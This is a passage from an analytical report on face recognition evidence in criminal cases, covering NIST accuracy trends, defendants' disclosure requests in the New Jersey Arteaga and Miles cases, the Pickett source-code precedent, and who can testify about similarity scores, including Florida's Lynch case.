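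Commercial vendors' embeddings have no common format, so an outsider cannot compare them directly. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, describe the templates submitted to NIST as "entirely proprietary opaque binary data" and see no prospect of a standard template, because it would require vendors to extract the same features. Face systems exchange photographs instead, whereas fingerprint systems could exchange minutiae.

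### Twenty times fewer misses

Developers accepted numbers without definitions because accuracy improved so much. Grother and colleagues repeated a 2013 test in which algorithms searched for people in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. The figures below show how often the best algorithm missed someone who was in the gallery.

| What counted as a miss | 2013 | 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
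| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| Right person below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

The strict threshold allowed a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery. NIST summarised the overall gain as twentyfold. That figure is fair for a detective who reads a candidate list, but it overstates the gain for a system that must automatically reject people who are not in the gallery.

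Progress was much slower before 2014. NIST (2018) put the share of failed searches at 5 per cent in 2010, 4 per cent in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to the "wholesale replacement" of older algorithms with deep convolutional networks, which work far better on poor photographs. NIST could not see inside the products it tested, so it did not separate the effect of the networks from that of larger training sets. But at least 28 developers had overtaken the best algorithm of 2013, and it is hard to think of another change that so many of them made at once.

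The choice of product still mattered a great deal, as some algorithms in the 2018 test failed in more than half of searches under certain conditions. Even the best algorithms often found the right person but gave the match a weak score. In a gallery of 12 million, a Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45 per cent of searches, but it missed 15.8 per cent with the strict threshold. In most of those extra misses, it ranked the right person first with a score below the threshold, so a weak score is poor evidence that a match is wrong.

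By 2019, NIST reported first-place miss rates close to 0.1 per cent for good portraits in a gallery of 12 million. But for at least 5 per cent of images, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. Kim and colleagues' 2025 review cites a miss rate of 0.13 per cent in a gallery of 12.4 million.

Accuracy on mugshots may now be near its ceiling. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a presentation by the head of a face recognition company, used NIST's data to show that mugshot accuracy had barely changed in three years. Errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs, which are often of lower quality, had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. NIST's August 2026 results show further gains on border photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which says it came first in all the mugshot searches, reports more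 than 40 per cent fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. The gap in accuracy between the leading companies has also narrowed, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*.

A lower miss rate does nothing to protect an innocent lookalike, however, if the robber's own photograph is not in the gallery.

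## What defendants have been able to find out about a face search

An innocent defendant who resembles the culprit needs a way to show that the search picked the wrong person. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to find, test and rebut the grounds of a decision. To contest a face search, a defendant needs four things. The first is notice that the police ran one. The second is the search's inputs and outputs, including the probe image, any edits to it and the candidate list. The third is the grounds of the match, meaning whatever led the software to score the defendant above other people. The fourth is a means of testing all this, such as the product's error rates or a chance for a defense expert to repeat the search.

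A defendant cannot request the records of a face search he doesn't know about. Rouse argues in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* that the secret use of face searches has prevented constitutional challenges to them. Two New Jersey cases illustrate what a defendant can obtain once he knows about the search.

### The robbery in West New York

On 29 November 2019, a man with a handgun robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hitting an employee with the gun and escaping with $8,950. The ruling of the state's intermediate appeals court in *State v. Arteaga* (Mawla, 2023) describes the investigation.

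Detectives sent a still from the surveillance footage to a state intelligence centre. An investigator there found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all the raw footage to the New York Police Department. A detective in New York captured a new still, searched the department's databases and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

The New Jersey detectives put Arteaga's photograph among five fillers and showed them to two witnesses, the employee and the shop's manager. The manager had not been there during the robbery but thought she had met the robber on an earlier visit. Both picked Arteaga. He said he had spent the day with relatives in Westchester County, New York. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use*, the family friend who could have confirmed this died of COVID-19 before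 doing so.

After Arteaga's lawyer learned of the face search, the defence asked prosecutors for thirteen items, including the software's name and source code and details of the probe, the candidate list, the database and the analyst. Prosecutors handed over two of the thirteen, the matched photograph with its score and the ten highest-ranked candidates for each probe, along with a few handwritten notes by the analyst. Many of the probes had two candidate lists, so New York had apparently used more than one database or more than one program, but the defence could not tell which.

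In May 2022, the trial judge refused to order disclosure of the other eleven items. She reasoned that prosecutors did not control the New York records, that the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the robber, and that the grounds for the arrest had come from the witnesses.

The appeals court reversed that decision on 7 June 2023 and ordered prosecutors to produce all eleven. It held that the New York police had joined the prosecution team when they ran the search at New Jersey's request, so prosecutors had to obtain the records. The court said the search still mattered after two witnesses had picked Arteaga because, if the software had found the wrong man, the robber's photograph was not in the line-up and the witnesses could not have picked him. The defence could also use the records to attack the investigation or to point to another candidate on the list.

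Arteaga had also asked the court to exclude the two identifications if prosecutors failed to produce the records, but it declined. The judges thought the line-ups were flawed, but not badly enough to keep the identifications from a jury.

### A request for "nodal points"

In item 3, the defence asked for a list of the "measurements, nodal points, or other unique identifying marks" that the system used, and the weight it gave to each. This was the only one of the thirteen items that directly concerned the software's basis for the match.

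A defendant could have asked the maker of a 1970s face system how it matched faces, and the maker could have listed every distance the software compared and the weight of each.

The court had a similar picture of the technology. In Mawla, it described software that finds nodal points, the "peaks and valleys" of a face, and compares them with the same points in other images. The result is a "faceprint", a coded map of the distances between features. The court cited a student's law journal note from 2013 and a law review article from 2021 for these descriptions. In the same passage, it explained that the software learns from examples and eventually concentrates on the features that have best predicted a match. A reader could easily conclude that someone could print out those features once training ends.

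An embedding system has no such list. A maker trying to comply fully with item 3 could hand over the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, but the software uses these only to align the face. A defendant who mistook them for the basis of the match would prepare to dispute the wrong thing.

The maker could also produce the network's settings and the embedding itself, but none of those numbers measures a cheekbone or a nose. Cosine similarity weights every number in the embedding equally, so a complete and honest answer to item 3 might be that the system compares 512 unnamed numbers with equal weights.

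Michael King, the biometrics expert, made much the same point in his brief in the later *Miles* case. He wrote that items 2 and 3, the source code and the list of measurements, would not be particularly useful because current systems rely on neural networks that are "not readily interpretable by humans". The prosecution quoted this in arguing against disclosure (Signorelli, 2025, *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State*). The concession is awkward for defendants, but it covers only two of the thirteen items.

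New York probably used embeddings to find Arteaga, but this is an inference. Mawla notes that the court had little evidence about the software. By December 2019, when the search took place, most developers had switched to deep networks, so a current product would almost certainly have used embeddings. New Jersey Monitor reports that a 2022 court order led the police department to release records showing it had used Clearview AI, but nothing links that company to this search. Police departments also keep old software, and New York once stated in its policy that its face recognition did not use machine learning. An answer to item 1, the product's name, version and year, would probably have shown whether the search used embeddings, and therefore whether item 3 could be answered at all.

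### How the case ended

Arteaga never got the records. On appeal, prosecutors said only that he should subpoena New York himself. They did not claim that they were unable to obtain the records. After they lost, they told the trial court that they could not provide them, largely because the police had made the match in another state.

By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail without a trial. He pleaded guilty and went home. He told New Jersey Monitor that he did it for his children. *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (Lerer, 2025) describes the sentence as almost time served. Lerer, a public defender who argued Arteaga's appeal, is not a neutral observer, but it is easy to see why Arteaga took the deal. A plea made on those terms is very weak evidence that the software found the right man, and no expert had the chance to check the result.

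The ruling bound other New Jersey courts, and Arteaga says a stranger in a courthouse cell hugged him and credited it for his own release. But in 2024 Lerer said prosecutors were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves. Some vendors also require police customers to sign non-disclosure agreements.

### Eighth on one list, first on another

*State v. Miles* began with a shooting in Jersey City on 5 June 2021. Police showed a confidential informant footage recorded about two blocks away, minutes before the shooting. The informant had not seen the crime, but recognised one man as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username.

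An officer used the man's Instagram profile picture as the probe, rather than an image of an unknown person from a crime scene. The police already had a nickname, an account and details of a girlfriend, and the search gave them a legal name. The officer reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles, and the informant later confirmed from a mugshot that Miles was Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in stills from a grocery shop's camera, taken about ninety minutes before the shooting. Nobody identified him as the gunman, and no camera recorded the shooting. A bystander had handed police a note giving the gunman's surname as Collins.

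Miles's lawyer copied Arteaga's thirteen requests word for word, and the trial judge granted them all. Prosecutors produced four pages of search results with two lists of ten candidates. One list ranked Miles eighth, and the other had five different photographs of him in the first five places. Lerer reports that NEC's software produced the first list and Rank One's the second, and that the results came without scores. Prosecutors also supplied a letter from the State Police, who had no record of any search in the case.

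These results are hard to interpret. A good algorithm should put five photographs of Miles at the top of its list if he is the person in the probe and the gallery contains all five. He may have come eighth on the other list because NEC's software scored seven other faces as more similar, or because it searched a different gallery, where the only photograph of him was old or badly lit. Lerer adds that a person who appears in a gallery many times has more chances of turning up in the results. The scores, the software versions and a description of the gallery would help an expert choose among these explanations. Someone who reads only an officer's report of a "positive match" would not know that there is anything to explain.

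On 24 June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered prosecutors to disclose two broad categories of information. Fasciale, writing for the court, rejected the idea that every defendant is automatically entitled to the same thirteen items.

The information falls into two categories. The first covers the tools, including the software's name, maker, version and year, publicly available documentation of its error rates, and information about the database and the operator. The second covers how the police used those tools, including the original probe, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. The court expects that a fair trial will require at least this basic information in most cases.

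The court refused, for now, to order disclosure of the source code and similar proprietary material. Under *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 New Jersey decision about DNA software, a defendant must show a "particularized need" for trade secrets once the other side has shown good cause to protect them. Miles, unlike Arteaga, had not supported his request with an expert's declaration, and his lawyer told the judges that he did not know how helpful the source code would be. Miles may ask again once he knows which products the police used.

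Fasciale also partly addressed the problem that had defeated Arteaga. If prosecutors fail to produce what the court ordered, the trial judge may choose a remedy. The opinion does not specify one, so a prosecutor who cannot get the records does not yet know what the consequence will be.

### If the jury never hears about the search

Prosecutors argued that none of this was relevant, because they did not plan to mention the search at trial. Signorelli (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey*, maintained that the informant's details would have led the police to Miles's sister and former girlfriend anyway. Both women recognised someone they knew in surveillance images, and neither looked at a photograph that the software had produced.

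That is a serious argument on these facts. In *Arteaga*, strangers chose from line-ups that the police had built around the software's candidate, but in *Miles* it is hard to see how a bad similarity score could cause a woman to mistake another man for her brother. The prosecution also pointed out that Miles's lawyer already had the candidate lists and could ask officers why they had ignored everyone else on them.

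The court answered that relevance does not depend on which evidence the prosecution chooses to present. The police used the search to investigate Miles, and he may question how they did it. Fasciale says Miles could use the records to cast doubt on the identifications, challenge the investigation, or suggest that someone else was guilty. Miles disputes that the police would have interviewed the same people without the search, but he can hardly argue this without knowing what the search contributed.

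The argument that the lists might point to another culprit is weaker here than in *Arteaga*, where the other candidates resembled the robber himself. The other candidates on Miles's lists resembled the man in an Instagram picture, so at most they were other people who might have been Fat Daddy. Miles's own sister also identified him in the grocery shop's footage. But the argument about the investigation is enough to support the ruling, and even the state's Attorney General, who opposed disclosing how the software worked, accepted that prosecutors should reveal the probe and the matches.

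### Which of the thirteen items have answers

The table sets out all thirteen requests, what might prevent an answer, and how the *Miles* opinion treats each one.

| Item | Information requested | Main obstacle | Position in *Miles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software's name, maker, version and year | None | Disclose |
| 2 | Source code | Secrecy | Refused for now |
| 3 | Facial measurements or "nodal points", with weights | An embedding system has no such list | Not addressed |
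| 4 | Error rates and the method of calculating them | Secrecy, or nobody has measured them | Disclose public documentation |
| 5 | Results in NIST's tests | None, if NIST tested that version | Disclose |
| 6 | Original probe | None, if police kept it | Disclose |
| 7 | Edited probes and a list of the edits | None, if police kept them | Disclose |
| 8 | Matched photograph, with its rank and score | None | Partly disclosed already |
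| 9 | Scores and the scale they use | None | Disclose |
| 10 | Candidate list, up to 20 names | None, if police kept it | Partly disclosed already |
| 11 | Database's size, sources, upkeep and access rules | None | Disclose some information |
| 12 | Analyst's report and notes | None, if they exist | Disclose |
| 13 | Analyst's name and training | None | Disclose |

Fasciale says prosecutors must disclose items 1, 12 and 13 about the tools, and items 5, 7 and 9 about how the police used them. The description of the second category mentions the original probe (item 6), but the numbers listed for it leave out item 6 and include the NIST results (item 5), which seem to belong in the first category. The numbering may be a mistake, and a prosecutor who followed only the numbers could wrongly withhold the original probe.

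Item 3 appears only where the opinion reproduces Arteaga's full list. The court neither orders it nor refuses it by name. It could fall under the "similar proprietary information" that the court grouped with the source code. If so, Miles might hire an expert, prove a particularised need and win an order for item 3, even though the list it describes does not exist.

Defendants can use answers to most of the other items whether the software relies on distances between features or on embeddings. A few need careful reading, such as item 8, in which the defence requested the "percentage of the match". A similarity score cannot supply that percentage, but the analyst can provide the score and the rank, and the scale requested in item 9 would help an expert interpret them.

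Secrecy is the main obstacle to item 2 and perhaps to part of item 4. A judge could order a vendor to disclose any unpublished test results it holds, but disclosure would not provide an error rate for blurred stills from shop cameras if neither the vendor nor the police ever measured one.

So the change to embeddings accounts for only one of the thirteen items, and it had little to do with what Arteaga and Miles couldn't find out. They would have been in the same position with a system that measured the distance between the eyes, because they lacked ordinary facts, such as the name of the product or how the analyst had edited the image. The records were in another state, or nobody could find them, or prosecutors considered them irrelevant.

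However, counting the items understates the importance of item 3, the only one that can't be answered. Most of the others help a defendant argue that a search was likely to go wrong, because the probe was poor or the product had a high error rate. A real answer to item 3 would have let him argue that the software measured his nose incorrectly. The closest substitute is item 12, since an analyst who compared the faces by eye may have written down which features seemed to agree. A defendant can dispute the analyst's reasons for choosing Arteaga from the list, but those reasons don't explain how the software put him there.

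### Disclosure in other courts

Cleveland police investigating a homicide in February 2024 obtained convenience store footage of someone who matched the suspect's description. A state intelligence group ran an image from the footage through Clearview AI. The ACLU of Ohio, which supported the defendant, Qeyeon Tolbert, says that police improperly hid their reliance on the search when they applied for a warrant.

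In January 2025, the trial judge barred prosecutors from using the evidence from that warrant. An Ohio appeals court reversed the decision in September. According to Signorelli's summary of the ruling, the judge had not found that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and had not considered whether the rest of the application justified the search. Neither point concerns Clearview's accuracy, so a defendant who discovers a face search behind a warrant may have to prove that the officer lied or was reckless, rather than that the match was unreliable.

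The defence did better in a military case, *United States v. Delisfort* (2025). The government admitted that it could not identify the defendant without the face search. It never gave him the list of other candidates, and it tried to rely on the result at trial without calling the person who had run the search. The court dismissed the case because of these and other failures, though prosecutors remained free to bring it again. The candidate list was item 10 on Arteaga's list, and the government could have provided it without revealing anything about the algorithm.

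In Minnesota, a judge in *State v. Archambault* (2024) excluded a face search from trial because the program was not reliable enough. The defence had also complained that the authorities failed to keep the original candidate list, which might have pointed to someone else. The judge saw no need to decide that complaint because the jury would no longer hear about the technology, and the case continued on the basis of a separate identification. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Miles*, where the prosecutors never intended to mention the search but the candidate list could still help the defendant. A list could also help a defendant after a judge has excluded the search.

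New Jersey may yet replace case-by-case disclosure with legislation. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, November 2026) describes a bill whose sponsors want to learn how police use the technology before deciding what restrictions it needs.

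## What source code, model weights and test access can each reveal

Tybear Miles must meet a "particularized need" test to get the source code. The test comes from a case about DNA software, and whether it suits face recognition depends on what an expert could find in each kind of program.

### A model that somebody wrote down

A DNA profile records which genetic variants, called alleles, a person has at a set of places in the genome, called loci. Each person has at most two alleles at a locus. When several people have handled a gun, their alleles appear together in one profile. Two people may share an allele, an allele may go undetected because there is too little DNA, and a stray fragment of DNA may add an allele from somebody uninvolved. Analysts often cannot tell how many people contributed.

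Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix deal with this by calculating a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unrelated stranger did instead

In the simplest case, the program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them. If three loci give 20, 5 and 0.1, the combined ratio is 20 × 5 × 0.1 = 10. The third locus favours the suspect, because the results at that locus are ten times more probable if he did not contribute than if he did.

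Scientists chose the equations behind these ratios and the assumptions in them, such as how often an allele goes undetected. The developers of both programs published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, kept the program's source code secret. Source code is the text programmers write to turn the equations into working software.

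### The Pickett test

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver as well.

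Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the software at a hearing under *Frye*, the test New Jersey then used for expert evidence. The trial judge refused, but the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Judge Fasciale wrote the appellate opinion, and also wrote the *Miles* opinion five years later.

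The court reasoned that a sound statistical method can still give wrong answers if the program implements it incorrectly. People write source code, so it may contain "bugs, glitches, and defects". Cybergenetics and crime laboratories had run 36 validation studies, but none checked whether the code correctly implemented the published method. Seven appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mark Perlin, Cybergenetics' co-founder and the prosecution's expert, wrote six of those and advised on the seventh. Upturn, a technology policy group that supported Pickett, added that the version used in his case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

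To decide whether a defendant has shown a particularised need, the judge weighs four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert
2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
4. anything else particular to the case.

Pickett met the test. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs, explained in 24 pages why he needed to review TrueAllele's code. The request covered the version used in the case, bug reports and records of changes. Under the fourth factor, the court noted that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test, but it cannot measure whether a ratio should have been 10 instead of 100. The court thought reading the code was the closest substitute for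 such a check.

### One fault in the code, fourteen found by other means

The court's best example was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed. *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson* explains that FST assigned likelihood ratios to DNA mixtures from two or three people. After a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code, Adams found a function that its developers had not disclosed. FST left out a locus, without telling the user, if the population frequencies of the alleles seen there added up to more than 0.97.

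At such a locus, nearly everyone's alleles appear in the mixture, so the result usually adds little to the case against a suspect. But it can help an innocent suspect who has a rare allele that the mixture lacks. If the third locus in the example above were such a locus, dropping it would raise the ratio from 10 to 100. For a suspect whose alleles appear in the mixture, dropping the locus would tend to lower the ratio slightly, so the function did not harm every suspect.

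*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) found that 104 of 439 samples triggered the function, which skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. Adams co-wrote the paper, so this was not a neutral test, but others can check the work because the news organisation ProPublica obtained an order releasing the code. The medical examiner's office stopped using FST.

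The court's other example, STRmix, is much weaker. Early in the opinion, the court says that analysts found errors after the company had to reveal its code. Nearly fifty pages later, it concedes that the errors had first been found through testing. STRmix (2021), a response by the software's developers, lists 14 coding faults in released versions, none of which was found through code review. Users or developers noticed three because the results looked odd. They found the other eleven by repeating intermediate calculations separately and comparing the answers. Outside experts had inspected the code three times and missed faults in it.

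One fault led Queensland's laboratory to issue 24 amended witness statements. The developers say the changes were minor and were all made before the cases reached court. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the court's concession supports their account of how the errors were found.

The FST case is therefore a good reason to read code, and the STRmix case is a good reason to test it. In both cases, experts could recognise a fault because a written method specified what the program should compute. Adams could compare FST's code with its published description, and STRmix's developers could rework the equations and get a different answer.

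### The same access to an embedding system

A face recognition product combines a trained network with ordinary code that handles steps such as alignment and ranking. The network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numerical values set during training.

An expert could look for faults in the ordinary code much as Adams did. If the program cannot find the eyes in a blurred still and uses a default position without warning the analyst, the expert could identify the line responsible, correct it and run the comparison again. The expert could also check the ranking code to see whether the program lists every photograph of a person or only the best one, which might help explain why Miles's two lists differed. But the police may have changed the threshold, so the expert would also need the settings they used.

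The code that describes the network is less informative. It might specify that the thirtieth layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, but the numbers are usually in a separate file of weights. If a vendor handed over all the source code without that file, the expert could not compute a single score. A request modelled on Pickett's should therefore ask for the weights explicitly.

With the code and the weights, the expert could run the probe and the defendant's mugshot through the network and reproduce the score, apart from small rounding differences. If the result did not match the police printout, somebody might have used another version of the software or a different edit of the probe. The expert could also run the unedited still to see how the score changed. To reproduce the defendant's rank, the expert would also need the gallery as it stood on the day of the search.

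This check is weaker than the one STRmix's developers used, because they could compare the program with equations. Getting the same embedding every time shows that the software ran the network correctly, but the expert has no reference for what the numbers should have been.

The expert in Francisco Arteaga's case also asked for the training data. Fasciale quotes the expert's view that without information about the model, its training data and its performance on relevant groups, the result could not be considered "scientifically replicable". Replicating a search does not require the training data, but the data could show that the network learned from few images of older men or few images from ceiling cameras. This would suggest where to test the network, but would not prove that the shortage caused a particular match. Retraining the network would not prove it either, because a different random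 start would produce different weights.

Query access lets an expert submit images and receive scores without seeing inside the system. The expert could test footage like that from the robbery, using people whose identities are known, and count how often images of two different people score as high as the defendant's match did. That would help a jury decide how much weight to give the match, though it would not explain why the defendant's score was high.

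| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show | Secrecy objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the program prepares images, applies thresholds and ranks candidates | What the learned numbers mean, or any score if the weights are missing | Rivals could copy the engineering |
| Model weights | The embeddings and score, for both the edited and original probe | Whether the numbers are correct, or a reason for the match | Anyone with the file and code could run the product without paying |
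| Training data | Which people and kinds of image the network learned from | Whether a gap in the data caused this match | The collection is valuable, and the people in it have privacy interests |
| Query access | How often strangers score as high as the defendant on similar images | Which step or facial feature produced the score | Enough queries could help a rival imitate the network |

### How far Pickett carries over

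*Pickett*'s reasoning applies well to ordinary code. A fault in alignment or ranking can lead police to the wrong person, just as FST's hidden function could inflate a likelihood ratio. Michael King's view that source code "would not be particularly useful" to a defendant is therefore a little too strong. Testing can miss a rare fault because correct results on some samples do not guarantee correct results on others, as the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews argued in support of Pickett. If a face program mishandled only images below a certain size, a test with larger images would not reveal the fault.

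The reasoning is weaker for the network. Reading FST's code helped because the program departed from its published method, but there is no published description of what each weight in a network should do. The court's point about true values doesn't apply to the network either. Nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, but testers can photograph people whose identities they know and check whether the software matches the right ones.

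Perlin defended his company's secrecy by telling Forensic Magazine, "Lawyers read, scientists test." His argument applies better to face recognition than to his own product. For most defendants in face recognition cases, query access to the version police used would probably be more useful than the source code. Code and weights matter more if the defense expert cannot reproduce the original score, or if tests give results that the vendor cannot explain.

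Another objection, made by Gagliardi, Disler and Reilly (2025) in *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police*, is that *Arteaga* stretched the *Pickett* precedent too far. *Pickett* concerned software behind an expert's testimony, whereas police usually keep face searches out of the trial. The brief accepted disclosure of proprietary material if prosecutors use the search at trial, or if the search produces a "random or uncorroborated lead". Arteaga's own case seems to meet the second condition, since the police had no other way to identify him when New York returned his name.

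### Trade secrets and the burden on police

Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a rival could profit from TrueAllele's code. He also thought that reading the code was unnecessary and hardly practical, since it has about 170,000 lines and a reader covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. Eighteen courts had refused to order independent review of the code, but the Appellate Division was unimpressed because those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on studies that were not independent.

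The police chiefs' concerns are more practical. Police departments do not own the software, and small ones may lack the staff or the legal right to produce its code. Vendors might stop selling to the police if each sale put their secrets at risk, and defendants might "weaponize" requests to overburden a department. The chiefs also compared face recognition to a confidential informant, whose identity the police can usually keep secret. The comparison is partly apt, since a vendor might withdraw just as an informant might stop talking. But unlike an informant, software cannot suffer retaliation and can be tested on thousands of questions with known answers.

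A protective order addresses much of the trade-secret objection by limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. Cybergenetics had offered Pickett's expert a supervised inspection with handwritten notes only, no chance to run the code, and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found no precedent for terms that strict and pointed to a model order for patent cases in northern California, which lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic penalty. Pickett's proposal barred anyone with an interest in a competing product. STRmix's developers already offer their code to defence experts under a non-disclosure agreement, so disclosure need not ruin a business.

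These orders disadvantage other defendants by limiting what reviewers can disclose. Adams reviewed STRmix's code under an order that, according to Pickett's lawyers, barred him from revealing exactly what the code contained. A judge in Washington State later wrote that Adams had found issues that "negatively affected" the software. STRmix replies that Adams testified only that he had learned things important for understanding how the software worked. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement without seeing the material he reviewed.

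An independent laboratory with no stake in the product could review the code and weights in confidence and publish its findings, so defendants would not each have to hire an expert to repeat the work. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended that groups unconnected with the developers evaluate DNA software and check that it carries out its methods correctly. The review would have to be repeated whenever the vendor changed the product.

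Supervised testing would meet most of the police chiefs' objections, because departments already query the software in ordinary casework. A defence expert could choose the test images, a police analyst could run them, and both sides could keep the results. No code would leave the vendor, though the expert might object to letting prosecutors watch the defence prepare its case. The police or the vendor would also have to keep old versions of the software, because a test of the 2026 product would be weak evidence about the searches that put Miles on two lists in 2021.

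## Who can testify about a similarity score

Even good test results need a witness to explain them to a jury. Four kinds of people might testify about a face search: the operator, who is the police analyst who ran it; a facial examiner, who is trained to compare faces by eye; a developer from the company that built the software; and an outside scientist, who studies such software but has not built or sold it. If the system compares embeddings, none of them can fully explain why the defendant scored higher than other people.

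### Four witnesses under cross-examination

Suppose prosecutors in the shop robbery case offered the score at trial, and the defence lawyer put the same four questions to each witness.

| Question | Operator | Facial examiner | Developer | Outside scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which image did police search, and who edited it? | Yes | Only from the records | No | Only from the records |
| Do the two photographs show the same person? | Can give an opinion, perhaps with little training | Can give an expert opinion | No | No, unless also trained to compare faces |
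| How often do strangers score this high? | Rarely | No | Yes, if the company tested similar images | Yes, with suitable test results or access to the software |
| Why did the defendant outscore the next candidate? | No | No | Yes for a system that measures named distances, but only in general terms for embeddings | Only partly, by altering the images and searching again |

The operator knows the most about the search itself. That knowledge matters because the operator's choices can change which candidates the search returns, as an expert who assists defence lawyers explained in an affidavit published by NACDL (2019). But a person can use the software without understanding it, and a jury may assume that whoever ran the search understands how the software works.

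A developer can explain how the company trained the network and how the software turns two embeddings into a score, but has a commercial interest in the product and usually wasn't there when the police chose the probe. An outside scientist is more independent and can tell the jury how often strangers would score as high on similar footage, for example one in 5,000. The scientist can't tell the jury whether the defendant is one of those strangers.

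Even finding the right witness can be hard. Perryman sued in Minnesota after police wrongly identified him as one of several robbers. The judge found it "unclear who exactly" had made that identification, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2023). Hennepin County allegedly prohibited its analysts from using face recognition to positively identify anyone, so an analyst who admitted making the identification would also be admitting that they broke policy.

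### The one-star match in *Lynch*

On 12 September 2015, two undercover detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself Midnight. He approached them before they could turn on their surveillance equipment, so one detective pretended to take a phone call and photographed him (Goldberg, 2021, *You Can See My Face, Why Can’t I?*). The phone was a cheap old model. The ACLU's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2019), which civil liberties groups filed in support of the eventual defendant, describes the photographs as blurred in places and taken from an oblique angle.

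The detectives did not recognise the man and sent the photographs to a crime analyst at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. She searched for one of the photographs among county arrest photographs using FACES, a system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida. FACES rated its candidates with stars. Willie Lynch came first with one star, and the analyst testified before trial that the other four candidates had none, according to Criminal Legal News.

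The analyst did not know how many stars a candidate could get. Government Technology's *A Florida Drug Case Could Set Precedent for Facial Recognition in Policing* reports that she also said, "I can't speak to the algorithms", though she understood that the system listed the most similar photographs first. According to the ACLU's brief, she said that the best match might be further down the list. Both statements can be true, because software can rank photographs by similarity and still put the wrong person first.

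Lynch's supporters emphasized the single star. Trivedi (2019), in *Florida Is Using Facial Recognition to Convict People*, asked readers to imagine an eyewitness who was only "one-star confident". That is a fair argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the match was weak, because one star could be a poor score out of five or the best possible score out of one. Like the scores for the two John Lennon photographs, the star meant little without its scale and some record of how often strangers received one. The ACLU also wrote that FACES had identified the other candidates with "similar confidence", which is hard to reconcile with the report that only Lynch had a star.

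More troubling, the analyst then sent the detectives only Lynch's mugshot, along with his criminal history, which included drug sales, and told them she thought he was the seller. The detectives agreed. Conarck reports in *Police surveillance technology under fire in appeal* that state prosecutors later conceded that showing a witness a single photograph is generally "highly suggestive", but argued that the three photographs from the drug deal reduced the risk of a mistake.

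The defence learned about the face search only by questioning the detectives and the analyst under oath, months into the case. Lynch asked for the other four photographs, but the trial judge refused. A prosecutor acknowledged that FACES was probably not reliable enough to use as evidence, so the case depended on the detectives' testimony that Lynch was the man they had met. The jury convicted him in May 2016, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

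Florida's First District Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2018. Lynch had argued that withholding the photographs violated *Brady*, but the court found no reasonable probability that they would have changed the verdict. According to a summary quoted in *Appeals Court Decision in Florida Facial Recognition Software Case Explained* (Rijock, 2019), the court reasoned that Lynch had not shown that the other candidates resembled him, and that the jurors had compared the detectives' photographs with Lynch himself.

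The first reason is circular, because Lynch could hardly describe photographs that the state would not let him see. The second is stronger, but jurors are also prone to error when they compare a stranger with a blurred picture. The Florida Supreme Court declined to hear the case because it lacked jurisdiction, so the ruling stood.

Another reason the appeals court gave shows why an operator can be a dangerous witness for the defence. Lynch's lawyer had said she did not want to call the analyst, who would have testified that the man in the photographs was Lynch. Calling the analyst would have let the defence show the jury how little she knew about the software, but her testimony would also have supported the detectives.

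### The software behind the star

The Perpetual Line-Up (2016), a Georgetown University study, reports that FACES used an algorithm from MorphoTrust. The version used to search for Lynch is not public, but it probably did not use embeddings. Developers switched to deep networks between 2013 and 2018, and FedScoop reports that such networks were not in use in 2014, so a police system would have had little time to adopt one before the search.

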